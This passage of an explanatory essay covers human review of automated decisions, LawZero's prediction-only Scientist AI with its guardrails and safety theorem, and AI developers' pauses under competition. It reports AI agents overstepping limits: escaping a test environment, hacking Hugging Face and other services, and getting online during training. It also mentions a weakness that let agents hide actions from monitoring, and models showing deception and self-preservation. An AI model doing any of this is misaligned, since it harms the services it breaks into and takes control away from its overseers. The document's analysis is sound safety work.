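In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments shared some of this concern. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise from April that kept the prohibition but made the contract exception easier to use, by letting a company call an automated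 decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

That clarification matters a great deal for online lending, where a person could almost always make the decision. Lenders would still have to offer human intervention, but only to applicants who asked for it, and many never would. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records that the governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks on the final law could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position, so Article 22 had not yet changed.

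### California's law on firing decisions

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, employers there may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate its output, for example with personnel files or interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer must discard it. The employer must also tell a dismissed employee that it relied mainly on the system. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) has the full text.

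Newsom had vetoed a broader bill a year earlier. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) quotes his complaint that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools. The vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Under the new law, an employer can still let software reject job applicants without anyone reading their applications, unless another law forbids it.

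Legislators also weakened the review itself. An earlier version of SB 947 required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a packer because a faulty scanner recorded only half of her parcels. A manager who checks the recommendation against the scanner's records will find that they support it. To discover the fault, the manager would probably have to talk to the packer or count the parcels.

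The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper investigation takes a manager five hours at $60 an hour, it costs $300, while an employer who sees only a one-in-five chance of a penalty would expect to lose $100 by skipping it. But public authorities can also sue for punitive damages, and once they show that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it complied. Large employers have more to fear from such lawsuits than from the basic penalty.

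### A decision or a signature

Some rules require a person to make the decision, while others can be met with just a signature. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had selected the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report. No doctor can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a rule requiring only a doctor's approval would have given patients almost no protection.

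European regulators have tried to rule out this sort of review. Under their guidance on Article 22, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. An Amsterdam appeals court took a similar view in 2023, when it ruled on Uber's dismissal of drivers whom the company's software had flagged for fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

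| Rule | What a person must do | Whether a signature could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1979, as amended in July 2026 | Perform the clinical functions that require a licence, with freedom to exercise independent judgement | Possibly, if the doctor is free to disagree but never has time to |
| California's SB 947 | Corroborate the system's output before the employer acts mainly on it | No, but the reviewer can reuse the system's own data |
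| Article 22 of the GDPR | Have real influence on the decision, unless an exception applies | No, but an applicant may find this hard to prove |

Reviewers are more likely to make a real decision when they have information the software lacks, enough time to use it and no penalty for disagreeing. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment benefited from patient histories because the software didn't have them. All three conditions cost money, so an employer under pressure to save will tend to cut back on them while still requiring a reviewer to sign off. Regulators could look at how often reviewers reject the software's output, but a low rate may mean either that the software is good or that nobody is checking.

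Airport security tests more directly whether operators are checking. Screening machines sometimes insert a false image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, and supervisors record whether the operator notices. A hospital could do the same with old scans of known cancers, and a lender could use applications that contain an obvious error. Reviewers who missed most of these would be adding little beyond formal approval.

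## Scientist AI, a system designed to predict and not to act

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is limiting its AI to prediction by choice, whereas most radiology software has stayed advisory because of regulation, liability and payment rules. Its project, Scientist AI, is the most prominent current attempt to build a highly capable AI system whose core estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, explained in *Introducing LawZero* that he wanted to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives because leading models were showing signs of deception, hacking and self-preservation.

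### Funding

LawZero opened in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Its donors included Jaan Tallinn, who had questioned Karnofsky about tool AI in 2011. On 25 August, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation. It did not disclose the amount, but its total funding had by then passed $35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. The Canadian government has since promised support, though LawZero could not yet say how much it was asking for, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. In February 2026, The Globe and Mail reported that LawZero and the government were discussing more than $100 million.

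These are small sums by the standards of companies that sell agents. At its February 2026 run rate, Claude Code alone brought in $35 million about every five days. Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an estimated $103 billion a year, so $35 million would cover about three hours of that spending and $100 million less than nine. Those deals also pay for serving customers, and testing an idea costs far less than running a global service. But with this money LawZero could not train a model as large as its rivals'.

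### From explanations to probabilities

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the design four months before LawZero opened. The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, each a set of causes and effects written in ordinary or formal language. An inference machine then averages over the theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is correct.

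The average gives more weight to theories that fit the data and to theories that are short. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight. Suppose two theories could explain why the 8.15 from Leeds is often late. One involves only the weather and takes 20 bits to write down, while the other adds a shortage of drivers and takes 23. The shorter theory starts with eight times the weight of the longer one. If the recorded delays are 16 times as probable under the longer theory, it ends up with twice the weight of the shorter one. If the shorter theory implies a 10% chance of a delay on Friday and the longer one implies 40%, the system's estimate is

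1/3 × 10% + 2/3 × 40% = 30%.

A real system would have far too many theories to list, so Bengio's team plans to train a neural network to approximate the average.

Ordinary training can produce a system that relies on just one of the theories that fit the data. A system that relied on the weather theory would put the chance of a delay at 10%. This hardly matters for a train, but if two theories fit equally well and only one implies that some action would be disastrous, averaging their predictions produces a warning that a system relying on the other theory would miss.

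Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals, and enough ways to affect the world. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview, describes the approach as pursuing intelligence while limiting the other two. The system outputs only a probability and keeps no memory between queries, so it cannot carry a plan forward by itself.

### Claims and facts

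A language model learns what people tend to write, including lies, flattery and mistakes. Scientist AI is supposed to estimate what is true, even though people would also have written most of its training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes dealing with this by rewriting the data to always distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X".

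Suppose a railway's website calls the 7.45 its most reliable train. The training data would record only that the website made this claim on a certain date. It would include measured arrival times as facts, along with proven theorems and the output of programs. The system would treat whether the 7.45 is the most reliable train as a hidden variable and estimate the probability that it is. If the claim is true, that helps explain the website, the arrival times and passengers' reviews, while the railway's wish to sell tickets explains only the website.

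Whenever a record states that someone claimed X, training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. Otherwise the system would get little practice at judging truth in subjects where nearly all the data is people's claims. Bengio and colleagues expect factual explanations to do well because a single fact can account for what many people say, but they present this as an assumption that still needs testing. It seems most likely to fail where people copy one another's mistakes and nobody has taken measurements.

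The same rewriting might help against prompt injection. A hidden command to forward the user's emails would enter the system as a record that somebody wrote those words, and the system is not trained to follow instructions. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, familiar tricks of this kind should become less effective, but the situation requires more study.

### Consequence invariance

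Even an accurate predictor can influence what it predicts. Suppose a widely trusted AI forecasts a 90% chance that a bank will fail. Customers withdraw their money and the bank does fail, though it would have survived if the forecast had been 5%. If the developer then keeps the version of the AI with the best record since release, this selection will favour versions whose forecasts come true because people believe them. It could produce a system that steers events, even though nobody asked for one.

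Consequence invariance is a rule against such selection. Training may score a predictor on how well it explains a fixed set of data, but not on what happens after people receive its predictions. Developers also may not use those outcomes to choose which version to release. The predictor may still estimate the effects of its own answers when asked. Developers can add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

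Bengio and colleagues express the rule as a symmetry. Let σ be a relabelling that leaves the past alone and swaps futures that were equally likely to begin with, such as two possible results of next year's election. If *J*(*Q*) is the training score of a predictor *Q*, and σ*Q* is the same predictor with those futures swapped, the rule requires

*J*(*Q*) = *J*(σ*Q*).

If a developer gave better scores to predictors that helped one party win, this equation would no longer hold, because swapping the two results would change the score.

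The protection is incomplete. In the paper's example, a number moves one step up or down at random, and the predictor's forecast sets the odds of each step between 25% and 75%. A predictor that obeys the symmetry cannot push the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would also have to push it towards −5. But it can push the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The amount of protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper does not analyse. Outsiders would also struggle to verify that a developer had followed the rule.

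Consequence invariance doesn't determine which forecast to publish about the bank, since either would turn out to be right. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, warns that asking an oracle to pick the prediction that is better for humanity requires specifying what "better" means, which is the difficulty oracles were meant to avoid. Bengio's team leaves the choice to separate software, which could publish the forecast with the lower predicted harm. People can inspect that software, but somebody still has to define harm.

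The rule also puts sellers at a commercial disadvantage. YouTube's recommender improved by learning from what viewers did after each suggestion. A company selling Scientist AI could not train it on which answers kept customers subscribed, or release whichever version customers used most.

### What the safety theorem proves

The 2026 paper's main result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, even with a safety filter in place. The theorem states that at every point in training,

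probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If all possible predictors are sorted into groups with similar training scores, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof takes a few lines because the result follows almost directly from the definitions of *C* and *R*. The result's usefulness depends on how small *C* and *R* are, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

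They expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. Their example is a filter that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause serious, large-scale harm, the filter might have to pass 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

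The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the figure is meant only to give a sense of scale. Real errors often have a common cause. A predictor that wrongly rates a certain kind of flattery as harmless might approve all 10,000 replies for that one reason, and the share of dangerous predictors could then be closer to 1%. The case for a small *R* is therefore weakest for harms that can follow from a single misconception.

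The argument for a small *C* is that consequence-invariant training does not reward predictors for being dangerous. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they shared some feature that improves the score.

The safety case also requires that a perfect predictor would be safe when used with the filter, which won't be true if the data contain too little information about some danger. It also requires that nobody has manipulated the data to cause harm. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, uncoordinated mistakes, interactions between several predictors, or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor.

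### What LawZero has built and tested

Neither paper reports results from a working Scientist AI. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the software that separates claims from facts, but gives no finished method for meeting them. It also leaves to future work an efficient way to approximate the average over theories. The 2025 paper notes that researchers had tried the most promising methods only on specialised theories, which were short enough for a much smaller network than leading AI systems use.

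Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test their claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Researchers would train many predictors and look for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because the search might have missed them.

In the short term, LawZero plans to adapt an existing language model into a safety filter. It would have to build the full system from scratch, because a model trained to imitate people might have picked up human drives. This means it cannot save money by basing the final version on a free model. LawZero also intends to earn some revenue, and The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's staff are developing products to sell.

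### Three proposed uses

The first use is scientific research. Scientist AI would propose theories, then suggest the experiments that would best separate the good theories from the bad. Suppose a drug damages some patients' livers, and the cause could be either a high dose or a rare gene. Giving a high dose to animals without the gene would help, because only the dose theory predicts damage. In animals with the gene, both theories predict damage, so the same test would reveal little. People would decide whether to run the experiment, and the result would go into the data.

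Gwern argues that systems which act will learn more than systems which don't. Much of that advantage comes from choosing what to observe, which Scientist AI could do by suggesting experiments without running them. Waiting for human approval matters little if an experiment takes three months, but far more if a rival's agent can run thousands of simulated experiments in an afternoon.

The second use is as a guardrail that checks another AI system's actions before they take effect. A company's agent would propose an action, such as deleting files. Scientist AI would consider the plausible interpretations of the company's safety rules and estimate the probability that the action breaks at least one of them. If that probability was above a threshold, the guardrail would block the action.

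Scientist AI would also check its own answers this way. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm, so the user gets no estimate.

The third use is to help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and how to build one. Bengio and colleagues argue that an untrusted agent would be a poor adviser because it might recommend code with hidden back doors. They think the world may eventually need a safe agent as a defense against a dangerous one. LawZero (2026) describes agentic extensions of Scientist AI as a current research direction.

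### Whether the whole system only predicts

LawZero assigns Scientist AI's searches and tool use to separate code that people can audit. The predictor still only predicts, but the complete system may do more. If the code runs a search, feeds the results to the predictor and chooses another search without anyone's approval, the code and predictor together form an agent loop. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the overall system "may thus be agentic" even though the predictor is not.

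Codex also runs in a loop that programmers can read, but Scientist AI is meant to differ in its model. Developers commonly reward the models behind agents for completing tasks, and such a model may acquire goals that nobody can find in its code. In LawZero's design, any goal should be in the code around the model, where an auditor can see it.

A short program could use the predictor to estimate how likely each of 50 actions is to achieve a goal, then carry out the most promising one. An auditor could understand the program and its goal in a minute and still not know what it would do next. Safety would then depend on the guardrail detecting a harmful plan.

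Tallinn's question about how easily someone could add a main loop also applies to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could turn it into an agent by asking it, in a loop, what an agent would do to reach a goal. To prevent this, they propose a guardrail on queries, security around the system, and laws and treaties. They say technical measures alone are not enough.

A guardrail against dangerous requests would do little to stop ordinary commercial agents, because requests such as booking a train to London are harmless. LawZero could refuse customers who build agents, or sell the guardrail without general access to the predictor. Buyers may also prefer a purpose-built agent. If a booking takes 40 steps and the predictor has to assess ten possible actions at each, it needs 400 queries, whereas an agent model can propose one action per step. The extra computation would discourage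 people from converting Scientist AI into an agent, but it would also make the converted agent less competitive.

### Bengio's answer to the economic argument

Bengio and colleagues largely agree with the economic argument about competition. They think companies build agents mainly because the most capable systems will be enormously valuable, and cite an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion today. They add that governments fear falling behind militarily, and that developers may play down the dangers because people tend to believe what suits their interests. In their view, competition selects for more autonomous systems, and global coordination is the only solution to such a race.

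Scientist AI is supposed to make it easier for countries to agree to restrict the most dangerous agents. They would give up less by doing so if they could get many of AI's benefits without those agents. This is a reasonable political argument, but a company deciding what to sell next year can't rely on such an agreement.

Bengio's team also disputes the charge that a prediction-only system would be less capable, partly because separating claims from facts adds information to the data without removing any. In their 2026 paper, they argue that a good Scientist AI could in principle reproduce a language model's next-word predictions, using the same kind of network, data and computing power. They call this an engineering requirement that they have not tested. The argument also covers only the prediction stage of training, whereas today's best agents get much of their skill from practice at completing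 tasks.

Another reply is that Scientist AI could learn from less data. The rules of the board game Go fit on about a page, and the program AlphaGo became better than any human by training on games generated from those rules. A good world model could generate training data in a similar way. But the rules of Go were known in advance, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that systems that must first learn how their world works have generally been less successful.

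LawZero claims that its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the training that makes predictions more accurate also makes coordinated deception less likely. Even if that is right, customers may not choose the predictor over an agent. For example, a traveller who wants a refund for a cancelled train gains little from a better estimate of whether the railway will pay.

### Selling a guardrail

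The guardrail avoids this problem because companies could buy it along with their agents. It could be worth paying for even when a human check is not. In the earlier example, a $20 human review that cut errors from 3% to 1% had a break-even loss of $1,000. If an automatic check costs five cents and cuts errors from 3% to 2%, its break-even loss would be $5.

However, Bengio and colleagues write that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or the agent may find ways around it. LawZero would then have to keep up with companies that spend hundreds of times as much. Adapting one of their models would be cheaper, but it would bring back the risks that LawZero wants to avoid by training from scratch. Checking an action might also take as much computing as proposing it, which would double the cost of running an agent.

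A guardrail would also raise false alarms. If it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, it will interrupt about a third of all 40-step tasks. A system that blocks an action whenever even one plausible interpretation of the rules forbids it will probably raise more false alarms than a less cautious one. Blocking can also do harm, for example if an agent has cancelled a traveller's old ticket and the guardrail then stops it from buying the new one. The 2026 paper assumes that withholding an output is the cautious choice, and notes that other situations need separate analysis.

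Agent developers can also build guardrails themselves, as OpenAI has done with auto-review. They know their models well and can include the check in the price. LawZero's selling point would be independence, since a developer that earns more when agents finish more tasks has a reason to set a lenient threshold. An insurer or regulator might trust an outside guardrail more for that reason, but neither paper has evidence that customers would pay extra for one.

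LawZero's guardrail business would also depend on other companies selling agents. If all AI products were prediction-only, the guardrail could still check chatbots' answers but would have no automatic actions to block. If LawZero charged for each check, it would earn more as agents did more.

A good guardrail would also make agents more attractive to companies. Suppose the five-cent check has cut errors to 2%, and a human reviewer would catch two-thirds of those that remain. The reviewer now prevents 1.33 errors per 100 tasks instead of two, so review breaks even at a loss of $1,500 per error, up from $1,000. A company that loses $1,200 per error would have kept its reviewer before, but would now save money by letting the agent act alone. Bengio and colleagues would prefer that nobody build powerful general agents yet, but they offer the guardrail in case companies build them anyway.

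## Developers' attempts at restraint under competition

LawZero is funded by donors, and hospitals have legal reasons to keep radiologists, but a company that depends on sales has to consider what its rivals will do if it holds back on autonomy.

### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms, A and B, each choose between selling agents and selling only prediction products. The numbers below are invented and could stand for yearly profits in billions of dollars.

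| | B restricts | B sells agents |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| A sells agents | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to sell agents or restrict their products to prediction and advice. If B restricts, A gets 10 by selling agents and 8 by restricting. If B sells agents, A gets 5 by selling them too and 2 by restricting. A does better by selling agents whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, because both end up with 5 when they could each have had 8 if both had restricted.

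Now suppose a law makes each seller of agents pay for the harm its agents can be expected to cause.

| Charge | A's best choice if B restricts | A's best choice if B sells agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sell agents (10 against 8) | Sell agents (5 against 2) |
| 2.5 | Restrict (8 against 7.5) | Sell agents (2.5 against 2) |
| 4 | Restrict (8 against 6) | Restrict (2 against 1) |

Mutual restraint becomes stable once the charge passes 2. At 2.5, for example, each firm does best by copying the other, so both might restrict or both might sell agents. Once the charge passes 3, as it does at 4, each firm does better by restricting whatever the other does.

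If the charge is between 2 and 3, A's better choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B restricting. With a charge of 2.5, A expects 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from restricting and 7.5*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*) from selling agents, so it should restrict if *p* is above 50%. The threshold is 20% with a charge of 2.8 and 80% with a charge of 2.2.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) discusses five conditions that help developers cooperate on safety, and each matches a number in this game. High trust means a high *p*. A shared upside raises the payoff of 8 that each firm gets when both restrict. Low exposure raises the 2 that a firm gets when it restricts alone, and low advantage reduces the 10 that its rival gets. A shared downside reduces the 5 that each gets when both sell agents. A charge on agents would also reduce the 10 and the 5. The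 paper also recommends correcting mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that developers' interests conflict more than they do.

### Races and shared disasters

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published a model of the race to develop AI in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each developer has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so the developer with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

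Suppose two developers know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Winning safely is worth 1, and seeing the rival win safely is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much a developer minds losing. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the probability that its win avoids disaster, the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*) by staying behind. If the follower instead cuts its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, it wins and can expect about *s* − Δ. Cutting safety is better for the follower whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader must keep *s* at or below Δ/*e* to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader's safety is at most 0.3 and the chance of disaster is at least 70%. If *e* falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, which reduces the risk to 40%.

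Armstrong and colleagues found that extra competitors can increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger can also increase when developers know more about one another's capabilities, because a developer that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win.

A disaster that hurts everyone is a weaker deterrent than a charge on the firm responsible. Suppose one firm's agents are enough to cause a disaster in which each firm loses *h*. If firm B already sells agents, firm A gets 2 − *h* by holding back and 5 − *h* by selling them too, so A sells them however large *h* is. A large *h* could keep two restrained firms from starting, but it gives neither a reason to stop once the other has started. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds even less restraint in a race whose winner gains a large advantage. Developers in that model deploy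 early, as if the risk did not exist, no matter how large the catastrophe.

*To regulate or not* (2019) makes the opposite assumption, that each developer bears the risk of its own carelessness. In its model, ignoring safety still lets a developer spend less and move faster. Real accidents fall between the two assumptions, since a company whose agent damages a stranger's computers may lose a lawsuit and some customers but seldom pays for all the harm.

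### Chatbots held back before ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot years before ChatGPT. It announced Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but let the public try LaMDA only in a small, tightly controlled app. CNBC reported that at a staff meeting in December 2022, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google also earned most of its money from search advertising, which a chatbot might undercut.

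Anthropic finished the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

Google and Anthropic stopped holding back their chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, according to The New York Times, Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March, and Google opened Bard to users in the US and Britain a week later.

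The New York Times also reported that OpenAI's executives rushed ChatGPT's release partly because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first. Anthropic was in fact holding Claude back, but OpenAI had no reason to count on that, and restraint doesn't raise *p* if a rival can't observe or rely on it.

Google withheld LaMDA and Anthropic withheld the first Claude. Both systems only wrote replies, so the companies were holding back prediction-only products rather than choosing them over agents. The episode is evidence about how long any kind of restraint lasts when one competitor doesn't share it.

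### Anthropic's changed pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures weren't ready for them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the unconditional promise. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

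An unconditional pledge commits a firm to restrict even if its rival does not. In the two-firm game, this is a losing choice unless the charge exceeds 3. The new policy follows the logic of the race model, in which only a developer with a lead can give up some of it for safety. But when several companies are close together, each can truthfully say it has no significant lead, so none of them pauses.

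### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Other developers, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents. OpenAI then reviewed its models' past activity and by late October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

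OpenAI's first response, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was to stop reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and to keep its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune reports that work on customer products continued.

A second pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. A research model that was supposed to be training without internet access had got online and reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it closed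 routes out of its test systems, and it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

OpenAI has not said how much the September pause cost. Its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, says only that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The new safeguards may end up costing more than the pause, which lasted eleven days, or about 3% of a year. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of the inference it monitors, which would add about $200 million for every $1 billion spent on that inference.

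The pause stopped work inside OpenAI on its most capable models, but the company still introduced Dots, its always-on agents, on 29 September, two days before training resumed.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. In mid-November, OpenAI still cited Astra as an example of a model it was holding back, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But it had released GPT-6.1 Sol soon after shelving Astra, so customers did not have to wait long for a new model.

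A model that goes too far when it acts might still make a good adviser. OpenAI could have considered selling GPT-6.1 Astra, the best-known shelved model of 2026, as a chat window with no tools, which would have truly restricted it to prediction. Instead, OpenAI held back the whole model, possibly for good safety reasons, since a model skilled at hacking can also give dangerous advice.

### Anthropic's delay

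Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones.

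Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security. But smaller experiments are continuing, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time. He also said the delay would grow if security had not improved enough by January.

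The cost of delaying a model depends on how much it would have earned. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October. If the new model would raise that by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $0.9 billion in revenue, plus any customers who moved to a rival in the meantime. That would be a substantial sacrifice for a company that had just gone public. But Anthropic kept selling Claude Code and its other agents.

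| Measure | What the developer held back | What it kept selling or launched |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic, until early 2023 | Chatbots that only wrote replies | No comparable chatbot |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest run for longer | Its existing agents |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days of training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Its existing agents, and Dots |
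| GPT-6.1 Astra | The release of one model | Earlier models, and soon GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic's November delay | At least six weeks of pretraining | Claude Code and its current models |

The 2026 measures delayed new agents, or the models that would run them, while older agents kept working for customers. None of the measures limited a product to prediction. OpenAI's ban on internet access comes closest to a limit on action, but it applies during training and does not restrict what the finished model may do.

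### Agreeing to slow down

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. The letter refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

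Amodei took up the phrase in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the others require rivals and governments to act.

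Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Within a week, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement that would reduce what customers got for their money. The subscribers did not object to a company slowing down on its own.

The complaint follows from the two-firm game. When both firms restrict, each earns 8 instead of 5, but this gain may harm customers, who go without a product they want. Competition law exists largely to prevent this sort of bargain between rivals. An agreement not to sell agents at all would probably be harder to defend than an agreement to slow training, because it would withhold a whole kind of product.

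Amodei wanted limited exemptions from competition law for work on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Officials were unenthusiastic. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The Justice Department's head of competition policy invited developers to bring him specific concerns. Official guidance from 2014 already lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but according to Mondaq, it doesn't necessarily cover agreements on how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

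### The White House accord and later promises

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

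The signatories met officials again on 3 December and set deadlines. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have board committees review their compliance by the same day. They also agreed to coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). None of these commitments limits how many agents a company can sell.

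Outside checks could still help build trust, because a rival deciding whether to hold back would learn more from an independent report than from a promise. In October, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported on a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

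OpenAI proposed a different kind of evidence in its November statement. It wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show at each one that their safeguards are good enough. It suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI has begun publishing its own progress on this measure.

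A limit based on perplexity would apply to predictors as much as to agents, so a very good forecasting system with no tools might have to stop at the same threshold as a model that runs thousands of agents. Publishing the figures could also backfire if Armstrong and colleagues are right about how information affects competitors, since a developer that sees it is only slightly behind has more reason to cut corners. Publication could, however, make a developer that is well ahead less afraid of losing its lead by pausing.

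### Binding rules

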